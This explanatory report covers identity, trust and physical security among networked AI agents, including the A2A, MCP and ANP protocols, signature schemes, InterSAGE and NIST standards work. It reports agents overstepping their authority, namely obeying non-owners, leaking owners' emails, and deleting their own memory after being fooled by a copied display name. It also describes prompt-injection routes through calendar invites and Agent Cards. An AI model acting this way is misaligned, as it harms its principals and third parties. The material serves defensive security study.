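# Identity forgery, trust between agents and physical security in an internet of agents

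## The internet of agents and its three kinds of security risk

An AI agent is software built on a large AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, messages or machines. For example, an agent can buy a train ticket for a traveller, while a chatbot can tell the traveller when the trains run. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Engineers are now building networks in which agents with different owners find each other, exchange messages and pass on tasks. Researchers call such a network the internet of agents. In *ACPs*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) contrast it with systems that a single vendor develops and runs. The engineers of a single-vendor system know every agent in it, but when a network includes agents from different vendors, the agents have to verify the identity of those that somebody else built.

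*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a trip in which the traveller gives one instruction and her agent deals with the agents of the hotel and the train company. An example with a robot shows more of what can go wrong. Suppose a householder's dishwasher breaks in a week when she is at work every day. She asks the assistant on her phone, an agent, to have it repaired. The assistant hires a repair firm's agent, which sends a robot, and the robot has to get through the smart lock on her front door while nobody is home.

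The assistant here is the orchestrator, the agent that chooses other agents and gives them parts of a task. The repair firm's agent is the assistant's peer agent and has its own principal, the firm, whose interests differ from the householder's. The robot is an embodied agent, which senses and acts in the physical world. The lock is only a device that opens for a valid credential, which is data that proves an identity or a permission.

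### One task, from request to open door

The assistant begins with discovery. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a firm publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its agent's provider, skills and address. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the file sits at a fixed path on the firm's web domain, though an assistant can also get it from a registry or from manually entered settings. Knowing which domain to try is harder. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, compare discovery to a search engine rather than to the Internet's name system, because the assistant ranks several agents that are all advertised as able to mend a dishwasher instead of looking up one known name. To rank them, it puts the descriptions from their cards into its language model's input. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have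 All the Cards*, place the trust boundary here, where an outsider's text influences the assistant before it has called any agent.

The next step is authentication, which means checking who or what is at the other end of the connection. The main tool is the public-key signature. The repair firm generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone who has the public key can test whether the signature fits the message. If someone changes a single character, the test fails. A passed test shows that a holder of the private key signed those exact words, but not that the words are true, and it is of little use if the assistant fetched the wrong public key. A2A also leaves much optional. According to *Agent-Canary-Mas*, a 2026 evaluation of agent protocols, a calling agent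 "may verify" the card's signature, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues add that the login is optional too.

Checking identity at every request takes time, so systems usually check it once and then issue an access token, a string of data that the requester attaches to later requests and that expires after a set period. An ordinary token works much like a hotel key card, which opens the door for whoever holds it, so a thief who copies the token can generally use it until it expires.

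Authorization means deciding what a party may do, which is a separate question from who that party is. The householder delegates some of her authority over the door to her assistant, which delegates part of that to the repair firm's agent, which in turn delegates it to the robot. Authority may shrink at each handover but should never grow, a rule called attenuation. The householder can open her door at any time, but the robot should be able to open it only once, on Tuesday between two and three.

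The assistant can now send the job. In Ghumare's account of A2A, it sends a Message, which may open a Task with its own number and a state such as working, completed or waiting for input. The result comes back as an Artifact, which here might be an invoice and a repair report. Neither agent can see the other's model, memory, tools or plan, so when the repair firm's agent reports that the robot is waiting outside, the assistant has little besides that message to go on.

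The last stage is action. The robot presents its credential, the lock checks it and a motor draws the bolt. Before the door unlocks, a mistake leads only to a cancelled booking, but afterwards the robot is inside the home.

Nearly every step before the bolt moves feeds text to a language model, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow someone other than its principal. Kong and colleagues distinguish direct injection, which a user types in, from indirect injection, which arrives through outside material. A language model receives its principal's orders and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them, so a line in an Agent Card, a quotation or a note about a delay can act as an order. A signature does not prevent this, because an attacker can validly sign hostile text.

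### What MCP, A2A and ANP are for

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The householder's assistant might use it to read her calendar or operate the lock. A2A, which Google released in April 2025, connects one agent to another. Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, explains that an MCP server returns data for the caller to interpret, while an agent behind A2A interprets the data itself. Over A2A, the assistant asks for a working dishwasher and the firm's agent works out what that requires.

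The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), developed by an open-source community, lets agents recognise each other without a shared account provider. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, a name that leads to a document containing its public keys. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how two agents make first contact. One sends its identifier and a signature with its opening request. The other fetches the public key from the document, checks the signature and returns a token for later requests. The paper's stated principle is to trust no participant by default and to grant only the permissions a task needs. The recommended version keeps the document on an ordinary website, as *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) explains, so the scheme needs no central account system but still depends on the web's domain names.

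*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) reduces each protocol to one question. MCP addresses what an agent can do, A2A addresses which agent handles a task, and ANP addresses how messages reach the right agent. The paper assigns the question of which agents deserve trust to a separate proposal, ERC-8004, a draft standard for identity and reputation registries on the Ethereum blockchain.

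### How much of this network exists

The best-documented use is inside single companies. Schifter's employer, the cloud data platform Eon, runs an assistant that routes questions to specialist agents. About twenty of them run in the same service and need no protocol. Eon uses A2A for the agents that had to run outside that service. Two of these are its own. The only case that crosses a company boundary is an agent that a customer's administrator connects, whose source code Eon will never see.

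Schifter also found that A2A has no dedicated field for identifying the user behind a request. Eon puts the user's identity in a field meant for tracking the conversation, which Schifter acknowledges works because Eon owns both ends of the connection. A householder and a repair firm cannot do the same, because each owns only one end.

There is less evidence of use between companies, and much of it comes from the protocol's promoters. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reports production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. It gives the number of supporting organisations, but not the number of tasks that passed from one company to another. *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, describes more specific cases. Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating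 system, and agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers so that users can start messages and calls through them. These cases do involve agents from different companies, but the companies are large and arranged the connections beforehand.

Open encounters between agents with no prior connection are rarer still. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found 310 public Agent Cards on 36.1 million domains, but their count misses agents reachable only through private registries or direct settings. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) maps 626 agents on an open network, the Pilot Protocol. They have about six trust links each, and 412 of them form one connected cluster. The study used metadata from encrypted traffic, so it shows which agents linked up but not what work they did for each other. Neither foundation lists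 a deployment in which one company's agent sends a robot into a stranger's home. The discussion of physical security therefore relies on experiments with assistants, robots and vehicles, and on inference from them.

### The taxonomy of Wang and colleagues

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Security of Internet of Agents*, sort the dangers of an internet of agents into threats to identity authentication, trust between agents, embodied agents, and privacy. Privacy threats involve leaks of personal or confidential information and are a separate subject. The other three classes together contain fifteen threats.

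| Class | Threat | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identity forgery | An agent misstates its capabilities to join a task, or an attacker fakes the owner's identity to pass a check |
| Identity | Impersonation | An attacker poses as another agent, such as the orchestrator, and gives orders in its name |
| Identity | Sybil attack | One attacker poses as many independent participants and outvotes the rest |
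| Identity | Privilege escalation | An agent gains more access than anyone authorised |
| Identity | Intent deception | An agent gets in for a legitimate purpose and then does something else |
| Trust | Hallucination cascade | One agent's invented fact spreads to others and distorts their work |
| Trust | Knowledge poisoning | An attacker plants false material in a store that several agents consult |
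| Trust | Adversarial attack | An attacker manipulates one agent's output so that the next agent errs |
| Trust | Jailbreak | Crafted prompts get an agent past its safety rules |
| Trust | Prompt injection | Text in the input diverts an agent from its principal's purpose |
| Trust | Free-riding | An agent contributes little or poor work and still takes the benefit |
| Trust | Collusion | Several agents coordinate, perhaps secretly, to fake agreement |
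| Embodied | Attacks on sensors | Sound, light or electromagnetic interference falsifies what a machine senses |
| Embodied | Contextual backdoor | A hidden trigger, such as an object in view, sets off harmful behaviour in a machine that otherwise acts normally |
| Embodied | Cross-domain safety misalignment | An agent refuses a harmful request in words but still produces the commands to carry it out |

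This is a useful inventory, but the boundaries between its classes are weak. Wang and colleagues file prompt injection under trust. Yet they file tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in the description of a tool, under privilege escalation and so under identity. The technique is the same in both cases; one entry goes by the method and the other by the result. An agent that exaggerates its skills counts as an identity forger, although it may sign everything with its own genuine key. That placement has practical consequences. Their summary of defences answers all five identity threats with access control, and access control cannot tell whether a correctly identified repair firm is any good with dishwashers. (In their fuller discussion they do add decentralised identifiers and continuous monitoring of behaviour.)

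The embodied class also omits the simplest route to physical harm. It lists false sensing, hidden triggers and a mismatch between words and commands, but not the case where a deceived agent sends a valid command to a machine that works perfectly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the survey that attacks on software can lead directly to unsafe physical actions.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers wrote text into a calendar invitation to try to make Google's Gemini assistant open a window through a smart-home system. The attack used prompt injection to exploit the authority that the user had given her own assistant, and its intended effect was physical. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) breaks a related attack from the same study, which streamed video of the victim, into stages. The invitation delivers the text, the text makes the model adopt a new role, and the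 model then acts beyond its task. Neither attack required forging a credential or tampering with a sensor. The 2025 study shows that the kinds of risk can overlap, but it covered one assistant and its user's own devices, so it doesn't show how often this would happen between agents with different owners.

Kong and colleagues instead sort the risks by whom the agent is communicating with: a user, another agent, or the environment. This makes it easier to see where hostile text came in, but the categories still overlap, since they place indirect prompt injection under communication between user and agent even though the text comes from outside.

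In the householder's case, one failure could lead to the next. A fraudster registers a domain that resembles the repair firm's and publishes an Agent Card there. The assistant mistakes the fraudster's agent for the firm's and hires it, which is a failure of identity. The assistant then treats that agent's messages as coming from its chosen contractor, and text in one of them leads it to grant entry at any hour of the week instead of one hour on Tuesday, which is a failure of trust. The assistant issues the token, and the lock, working as designed, accepts it, opens the door and logs an authorised visit.

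The fraudster could also attack without the false domain. If the genuine firm's agent relays a poisoned message from a parts supplier, every signature will be valid, but the assistant may still grant too much.

Problems with the machine can also affect the agents. Suppose interference corrupts the robot's sensors as it leaves, and it reports the door shut when the door is ajar. The firm's agent relays the report unchanged, the assistant marks the task complete, and the door stays open until evening, even though both agents' identities are genuine.

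Because failures carry over, a control late in the sequence can limit damage that began early. If the householder has set the lock herself to admit visitors only during the booked hour, the fraudster has access for that hour instead of a week, even if nobody has noticed the false domain or the injected text. The setting doesn't help if the robot has left the door open.

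## How an agent proves who it is

Before the householder's assistant gives anyone her address and the hours when nobody is home, it has to verify that it is dealing with the repair firm's agent. A name doesn't prove this, because any program can send any name. In practice, the agent proves its identity by signing with the firm's private key, which no other program can do.

### Challenge and response

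The assistant challenges the agent by sending it a nonce, a random number the assistant has never used before. The agent signs the nonce with its private key, which never crosses the network, and returns the signature. The assistant accepts the signature only if it verifies against the firm's public key.

If the agent instead signed a fixed sentence, such as "this is the repair firm's agent", someone who recorded the exchange on Tuesday could send the same bytes on Wednesday and pass the check without the key. This is called a replay attack. The nonce prevents it because the recorded signature covers Tuesday's number, and the assistant sends a different number on Wednesday. The number has to be long enough that it never repeats. In *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposed set of security protocols for agents, the nonce is 32 random bytes, which allows 2²⁵⁶ values, and it expires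 after 60 seconds.

A nonce alone doesn't stop a fraudster from relaying messages between the assistant and the genuine firm. He can forward the assistant's nonce to the firm as his own challenge, then pass the firm's signature back to the assistant. Careful protocols therefore make the agent sign more than the nonce. In TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections, the server signs a digest of the whole opening exchange, including both sides' random numbers and the temporary keys for that connection. A signature that the fraudster gets from the firm is then valid only for his own connection to the firm.

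The assistant still has to check whose public key it has been using. It needs a statement that the key belongs to the repair firm, signed by somebody it already trusts. The signer's key may need a signed statement of its own, and the chain ends at the trust anchor, a key that the assistant's maker or owner installed beforehand.

The access tokens that follow this check are weaker evidence of identity. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that neither ordinary tokens nor API keys prove identity. An API key is a fixed string that gives any program that sends it access to a service. One remedy is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the requester signs each request with a private key that matches the token, so a thief needs both.

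### What each scheme ties the key to

Every scheme in the table uses public-key signatures. They differ in what a valid signature allows the verifier to conclude.

| Scheme | What the key stands for | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| TLS certificate | A web domain | A certificate authority that checked who controls the domain |
| SPIFFE | A running workload inside an organisation | The organisation's own identity server |
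| Decentralised identifier with verifiable credentials | A key holder, plus claims about that holder | The issuer of each claim |
| Signed Agent Card | The card's publisher | Whoever vouches for the publisher's key |
| HTTP message signature, as web agents use it | The operator of the visiting agent | The operator's key directory, usually on its own domain |

To get a TLS certificate, the repair firm shows a certificate authority that it controls its domain, for example by placing a particular file on its website. The authority then signs a certificate that links the domain name to the firm's public key. A fraudster can get an equally valid certificate for a lookalike domain in the same way. Zou and colleagues point out that a certificate also does not show who built the agent, what code it runs or who authorised its deployment. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but under mutual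 TLS the caller does too, so the firm's agent could also check the assistant.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, lets a company tell its own programs apart, such as a dispatch agent and a billing agent, without storing a password in a file. When a program starts, identity software on the same machine gets information about it from the operating system or hosting platform, compares that with a list that administrators drew up, and issues a short-lived credential. The credential is of little use to outsiders unless they accept the company's identity server as a trust anchor.

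Anyone can create a decentralised identifier, so a signature made with its key shows only that the same key holder has come back. Verifiable credentials add claims signed by others. For example, a dishwasher manufacturer might sign a statement that the holder of a certain identifier is an approved repairer. The repair firm's agent presents this statement and signs the assistant's nonce. The assistant then checks the manufacturer's signature to confirm that the manufacturer made the claim, and the agent's signature to confirm that the agent holds the identifier's key. The assistant or its principal still has to decide whether the manufacturer's approval is worth anything.

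The publisher of a signed Agent Card signs the file in advance, without a nonce. The signature is useful when the card arrives through a registry, but anyone can copy the card along with its signature. The assistant therefore still needs a live check, normally TLS, on the program at the card's address.

HTTP message signatures let a website check whose agent is visiting it. The agent signs selected parts of its request, such as the address it wants and the time, and points to a directory where its operator publishes public keys. Sending a challenge before every request would add overhead for a busy site, so the agent includes creation and expiry times to limit how long a copied request can be reused. Preventing reuse before the expiry time also requires the agent to add a nonce (a value used only once) and the site to keep a list of the nonces it has seen.

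Most of these schemes, in their usual web form, depend on domain names. If the repair firm lets its domain lapse and someone else registers it, the new owner can get a certificate, publish new keys and sign a new Agent Card. A verifier that has stored the firm's old key may detect the change, but one dealing with the firm for the first time has no earlier key to compare.

### Why agents are harder to identify than servers

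An agent's identity is less fixed than that of a web server, which usually keeps one name for years and acts for one owner. Thousands of households may use the same assistant, with the same model and code, so each copy needs its own key to distinguish it from the others. If all the copies share a key, a verifier can establish that one of them signed, but not which.

According to NIST, users commonly give agents their own passwords. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials instead, linked to the user or system that operates them. Giving agents their own credentials is easier inside a company than with the public, because a shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST expects users to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

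Agents can also be very short-lived. An orchestrator may start one for a single task and shut it down a minute later, while the credential it used stays valid for months. According to NIST, not everyone who deploys such agents realises that the agents' credentials should be just as short-lived.

It is also unclear what counts as the same agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether the data that identify an agent should be fixed or last only for a task. If the repair firm replaces the model or rewrites the prompt, its agent will behave differently but keep the same key. The assistant can therefore learn little about the agent it is now dealing with from a name that stays the same through every such change. But if the name changed with every edit, the agent could never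 build up a history under it.

Finally, one agent may serve several principals. The firm's agent books visits for dozens of customers and also acts for the firm, but its signature is the same on every message. The receiver needs further data to know which principal a request represents, and Schifter found that A2A has no dedicated field for this.

### Attesting the running code

Remote attestation addresses the problem of changing code by letting a verifier check which software a machine has loaded. A security chip, or a protected part of the processor, holds a private key that the manufacturer vouches for. As the machine loads software, it computes a hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes if the component changes. The verifier sends a nonce, and the hardware signs it together with the fingerprints. The verifier then checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the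 fingerprints with those of versions it accepts. The householder's assistant could leave this comparison to a specialist service. RFC 9334, the 2023 architecture for remote attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes such an arrangement.

This works well for a fixed program whose approved versions somebody has examined, but it covers less of an agent. The repair firm's agent may be a small program that sends its text to a model on another company's servers, so the firm's machine can attest only the small program. If the firm runs the model itself, including the model's weights and standing prompt in the fingerprint would help. But the fingerprint can't cover messages that arrive later. Prompt injection doesn't change the attested code, so an agent that is following injected instructions will still pass attestation.

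Hardware is another limit. Zou and colleagues treat key extraction from hardware as something their protocols can't prevent. Many agents also won't run on suitable machines. In its August post, NIST reports a widespread belief that cloud deployments will make better use of hardware protection, but it expects people to keep running agents on their own computers as well.

### InterSAGE's Agent Identity Card

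Zou and colleagues published InterSAGE in August 2026. Its central credential, the Agent Identity Card, records an agent's origin under four headings, with a different party responsible for each.

The developer is whoever wrote the agent and holds a signing key enrolled with what the paper calls the Global Agent Registry. The code package is a hash of the agent's code. The operator is a person who has logged in through an account such as Google's or GitHub's. The deployment context is the customer account, environment and region in which the agent runs. For the repair firm's agent, the developer might be a software company, the operator an employee of the repair firm, and the context the firm's live booking system. The registry checks or records all four, then signs a card that also contains the agent's public key and the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use.

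The separation is meant to stop a thief who steals the repair firm's login from passing off his own program as the software company's, because he has neither the company's key nor a matching code hash. Zou and colleagues argue that other schemes bind only one of these things. SPIFFE binds a workload, and a decentralised identifier binds a key holder. In their own design, a separate component called the kernel holds the agent's private key and signs on request, so a message that hijacks the language model can't make it reveal the key. The hijacked agent can still request signatures, so the design relies on the kernel to refuse those that nobody has authorised.

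Some of the claims go further than the design as printed. The authors write that each of the four dimensions carries its own independently verifiable signature, yet their formula for the card is

Card = Sign_registry(identifier ‖ public key ‖ maximum permissions),

where ‖ means joining the items together. This contains one signature, the registry's. An assistant that receives such a card is relying on the registry for all four facts, and an honest registry is indeed one of the paper's stated assumptions. The registry also checks the code hash when it issues the card, not each time the agent runs. The paper explains what happens when an agent's key changes but not what happens when its code does, which is the more frequent event.

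The handshake has weaknesses too. Each side generates its own nonce, signs it and sends both to the other. Because neither side signs a nonce that the other chose, someone who recorded a nonce and its signature could send them again. Zou and colleagues argue that replay is impossible because each nonce works once and expires, but the signature as printed covers neither a time nor a recipient, and a receiver would need a record of every nonce it had ever accepted to detect a repeat. The two sides then compute a shared secret by hashing the two nonces and the two signatures. All four values have crossed the network, so an eavesdropper could also compute the secret unless another layer, such as TLS, encrypts the exchange.

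These faults look repairable. Each side could sign the other's nonce, and a standard key exchange could supply the secret. A formal proof tends to expose faults of this kind, but there isn't one yet. The authors say in one passage that they "prove" the security properties, but elsewhere they defer detailed proofs, performance benchmarks, implementation details and adversarial testing to later work. They call their work a positioning paper, and it is best read as a proposal for what an agent's identity should contain.

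### What is standard and what is still a draft

Most of the standards on which agent identity could be built are finished. The IETF has published TLS, OAuth 2.0 (the usual system for issuing access tokens) and DPoP as standards-track RFCs, its numbered specifications. It added HTTP message signatures in 2024 as RFC 9421. The World Wide Web Consortium approved version 2.0 of its verifiable credentials model in May 2025. None of these standards defines an identity system specifically for agents.

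Standards for how agents prove their identity are at an early stage. In 2025 the IETF chartered a working group, Web Bot Auth, to define how crawlers and agents should identify themselves to websites, with HTTP message signatures as the starting point. Another group, WIMSE, works on identity for programs that run across several systems. NIST still listed its work among "emerging standards" in August 2026. MCP bases its authorization on OAuth 2.1, which was itself a draft when Booth and colleagues wrote in February. An Internet-Draft is a weak sign of progress, since anyone may submit one and submission does not mean the IETF endorses it.

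In 2014, the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards, finished OpenID Connect, which lets one service confirm to another that a person has logged in. The Foundation's community group on AI and identity published a white paper on agents in October 2025 as a call to action. In comments to NIST the following March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the identity and access layer on which agents depend as "still maturing in its use and deployment". Zou and colleagues consider OpenID Connect for Agents, a single author's 2025 proposal, the most concrete extension so far. The FIDO Alliance, whose standards underlie passkeys, is looking at credentials that would link an agent to its user, but NIST describes that work as early.

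NIST's role is to show organisations how to apply such standards. Its concept paper proposes a demonstration that might use OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, among others. The first effort covers agents that a company runs for itself. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources, and the repair firm's agent is an external agent of this kind to the householder's assistant.

Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a talk on 10 November, counts more than 600 formal responses to the paper and still describes the demonstration as planned. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives its status as soliciting comments. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

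On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. On 27 October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. The principles cover consumer as well as company use, so the planned demonstrations may come closer to the householder's case than the February paper did.

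### For and against a lasting identity

If a robot floods the kitchen, the householder needs to know which firm to pursue, and a key that lasted only as long as the agent won't help her. NIST argues more generally that when people and agents share credentials, nobody can establish afterwards who acted, which matters most in payments and in the handling of health records. A lasting identity also keeps a record of good and bad conduct under one name, so a firm that cheats a customer can't return as a stranger, provided that new identities are hard to get.

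The same permanence makes tracking easy. In InterSAGE's current design, an agent that requests a service reveals every attribute on its card to the agent that provides it. If the householder's assistant carried such a card, the repair firm, a hotel and a train company would all see the same identifier, and they could compare records to work out what she did that week. The card's operator entry would link all of it to her login. The registry could also learn a lot, because in direct connections each side queries it during the handshake. Storing earlier answers would reduce the number of queries.

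Zou and colleagues acknowledge the exposure and suggest zero-knowledge proofs as future work. These let an agent prove that it has a permission without revealing anything else about itself. OpenID Connect already offers a simpler measure, which lets a login provider give each service a different identifier for the same person. The repair firm and the hotel could then not match their records by identifier. The provider could still connect the identifiers if the householder's assistant did something wrong, so accountability would depend on the provider's rules for when to do so.

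Small developers have a different complaint about InterSAGE, which requires developers to enrol with the registry and lets any agent refuse to deal with others unless their developers are on its list. A sound program by one person could fail that test while a mediocre one from a large company passes. Vouching doesn't have to be expensive. For example, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, has issued web certificates for free since 2015. It can do so because it checks only that an applicant controls a domain, and a fraudster can control one too. More thorough checks cost more, which is hardest on the smallest applicants.

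A registry that everyone needs is a single point of failure. Zou and colleagues compare theirs to a certificate authority and say a compromise would be catastrophic. Several registries could recognise one another, but they would need agreements that the paper leaves for later. Decentralised identifiers let anyone create a name without permission, but somebody still has to vouch for the name's owner. Du and colleagues leave open whether central platforms should allocate agents' identifiers.

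Much of this conflict eases if one side of a transaction can reveal less about its identity than the other. The repair firm is sending a machine into a private home, so it is reasonable to ask the firm for a lasting, public identity. The householder's assistant only has to prove that it is authorised to book the visit, pay for it and open that door, and using a different identifier with each firm would be enough. NIST's principles allow this difference, since Biometric Update reports that organisations are to apply them according to the risk of the transaction.

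## How agents, owners and users are impersonated

An impostor can steal a key or password to pass a check, or look for a point where a program or person relies on something weaker than a signature. He seldom has to break a signature. Attackers and researchers have tried five routes, each targeting a different check.

| Route | What the impostor presents | Check it defeats | What can still expose him |
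|---|---|---|---|
| Copied display name | The owner's name on his own account | Reading the name on a message | The account's permanent number, or its key |
| Look-alike service name | His own service under a trusted service's name | Finding a service by its name | An address or key recorded at enrolment |
| Stolen credential | A genuine password, token or key | The login itself | A second secret, or unusual behaviour |
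| Synthetic voice or face | A generated likeness of the owner | Comparison with a stored sample | Confirmation on a device the owner enrolled earlier |
| Invented person | A new account with a made-up history | Counting the people who vouch for something | Inspection of the thing they vouch for |

### A copied name in a new channel

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026) tried the simplest route on agents with working accounts and tools. They built six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and a computer's command line. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, in effect its principal, and people could reach it by email or on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the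 agents misbehave.

In the study's eighth case, a researcher kept asking an agent called Ash for information about other people, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and asked again in the same channel. Discord lets users change their display names but not their user IDs. Ash detected that the user ID didn't match Chris's and refused again.

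Next, the researcher opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. In that channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange, and it accepted the display name and the tone of the messages as proof of identity. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

The account's permanent ID still differed from the owner's, but in the new channel Ash had nothing to compare it with. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent has it at the start of every conversation. That would help on Discord, but an agent that also takes orders by email or phone needs an equivalent for each.

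An agent can't confirm a person's identity just by questioning them. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes models that correctly answered that they could not verify a user's claim to be their developer. When the user asked them to check the claim by asking him questions, they could end up declaring him verified, although the only new evidence was text from the same conversation. Two of the models, Qwen and Mistral, denied that being verified gave him any extra access. The false verification therefore becomes a security breach only if the software around the model acts on it.

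Labels also affect how agents treat each other. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrator four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal, and changed the labels showing which models they ran on. When they swapped the "same model family as the orchestrator" and "different family" labels, the orchestrator obtained the harmful response almost three times as often. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three defences they tried.

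They also report that orchestrators acted on the harmful advice in an average of 72% of the cases where another subagent had contradicted it, across 16 combinations of model and software. Such cases were uncommon. Of 27,826 valid runs, they list only 760 in which the harmful subagent kept its authority after a contradiction.

### Strangers who don't pretend to be anyone

In the second case in *Agents of Chaos*, people who did not own the agents got them to carry out requests without using a false name. They asked Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, to run commands, list and transfer files, and disclose emails. The agents did most of what they asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but gave away the owner's private email address in the process. After a stranger told Ash, one of the Kimi agents, that time was running out, Ash sent him a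 list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine.

This is a failure of authorization, because the agents obeyed these people without mistaking them for their owners. Better proof of identity would not have changed that. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which the software had authenticated every peer agent. Agents still broke their permissions in 61 of 80 attack cases that showed them where a report had come from. The experiment included no false identities, so it can't show how much authentication helps.

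A single case is enough to show that a failure is possible with real tools, but case studies don't measure how often it occurs. Shapira and colleagues state that they did not set out to estimate rates. Several researchers tried and failed to pose as an owner before one succeeded, and the team didn't document every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

The cases can't be used to rank the models either. The copied name fooled Ash, but the published case doesn't include the same test on the Claude agents. Even two agents with the same model and owner could behave differently. When a researcher asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. The agents also had unrestricted access to the command line and ran on an early, buggy version of OpenClaw.

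*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) turns six of the cases, including these two, into scripts for testing a system that asks for approval before an agent acts. Each script reproduces the general form of the manipulated agent's tool calls. Such a test can measure whether a defence blocks those calls, but not how often a model would be tricked into making them.

### Two services with one name

The fraudster with a lookalike web domain relies on the assistant or the householder misreading an address. Software can mistake one agent for another even when it reads the name correctly, because A2A treats the name on an Agent Card as text for people to read and doesn't require it to be unique. The card has no other stable identifier.

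Suppose the householder's assistant has enrolled two repair firms, and the second firm renames its agent to match the first. If the assistant's software stores each connection under the name on the agent's card, the second entry may replace the first. A message meant for the first firm that contains her address then goes to the second. TLS does not detect this, because the connection leads to the second firm's domain and the certificate is valid.

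*Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kumar, 2026) reports this fault in seven open-source implementations from six organisations, including Google, UiPath and Mozilla. In Kumar's tests, six implementations sent the impostor a request meant for the trusted agent. The seventh put both agents on one message route, where local settings decide which agent receives the request.

The attack works only if the host has already admitted the impostor and the software happens to select the impostor's entry. Kumar saw no case in which the impostor obtained a credential belonging to the trusted agent. The impostor receives the message and can answer it. In two of the projects, that answer then reached a model that could use the host's own tools, which could allow prompt injection. Kumar chose the seven projects because they had the fault, so they don't show how common it is.

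He also describes seven implementations without it, several of which reject duplicate names. He proposes routing messages by a stable identifier tied to the address where the agent enrolled, and using names only for display. Every message to the first repair firm would then go to the address the assistant had originally recorded, whatever the second firm called itself.

### Stolen passwords under an agent's name

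A thief with a stolen credential can log in as someone else without breaking the login system. Agents make such thefts more rewarding because one agent may hold several credentials. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) notes that these agents often load credentials for email, cloud services and local tools. It also warns that logging in to an OpenClaw agent is closely tied to controlling what it executes, so a thief with the right token may be able to give the agent orders as well as read messages.

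Attackers can pose as a known AI agent while trying stolen passwords. In *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, Pogorelec (2026) reports figures from the security company Cequence for one week in October. An online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent, and every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The visitors were trying stolen pairs of usernames and passwords in bulk, which is called credential stuffing. The number of these visits was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

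The label in such cases is usually the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or program sends to a website to identify itself. Anyone can put any name in it. A site that lets well-known agents through based on this string makes the same mistake as Ash, which accepted a display name as proof of identity. An impostor doesn't have the agent operator's key, so the HTTP message signatures described earlier would expose the forgery.

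Cequence also found a genuine agent that identified itself as a normal desktop browser throughout its visits to a telecoms carrier's sites. New automated traffic appeared there the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent logged in, passed multi-factor authentication, read bills and put devices in shopping carts.

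The timing of a browser update revealed that the traffic was automated. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while this traffic went from almost no adoption to around 98% in about 48 hours, as would happen if one operator updated a whole fleet of browsers at once. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the traffic's transactions as automated but not malicious. The login could not have distinguished the agent from a customer, since the agent passed every step that a customer would.

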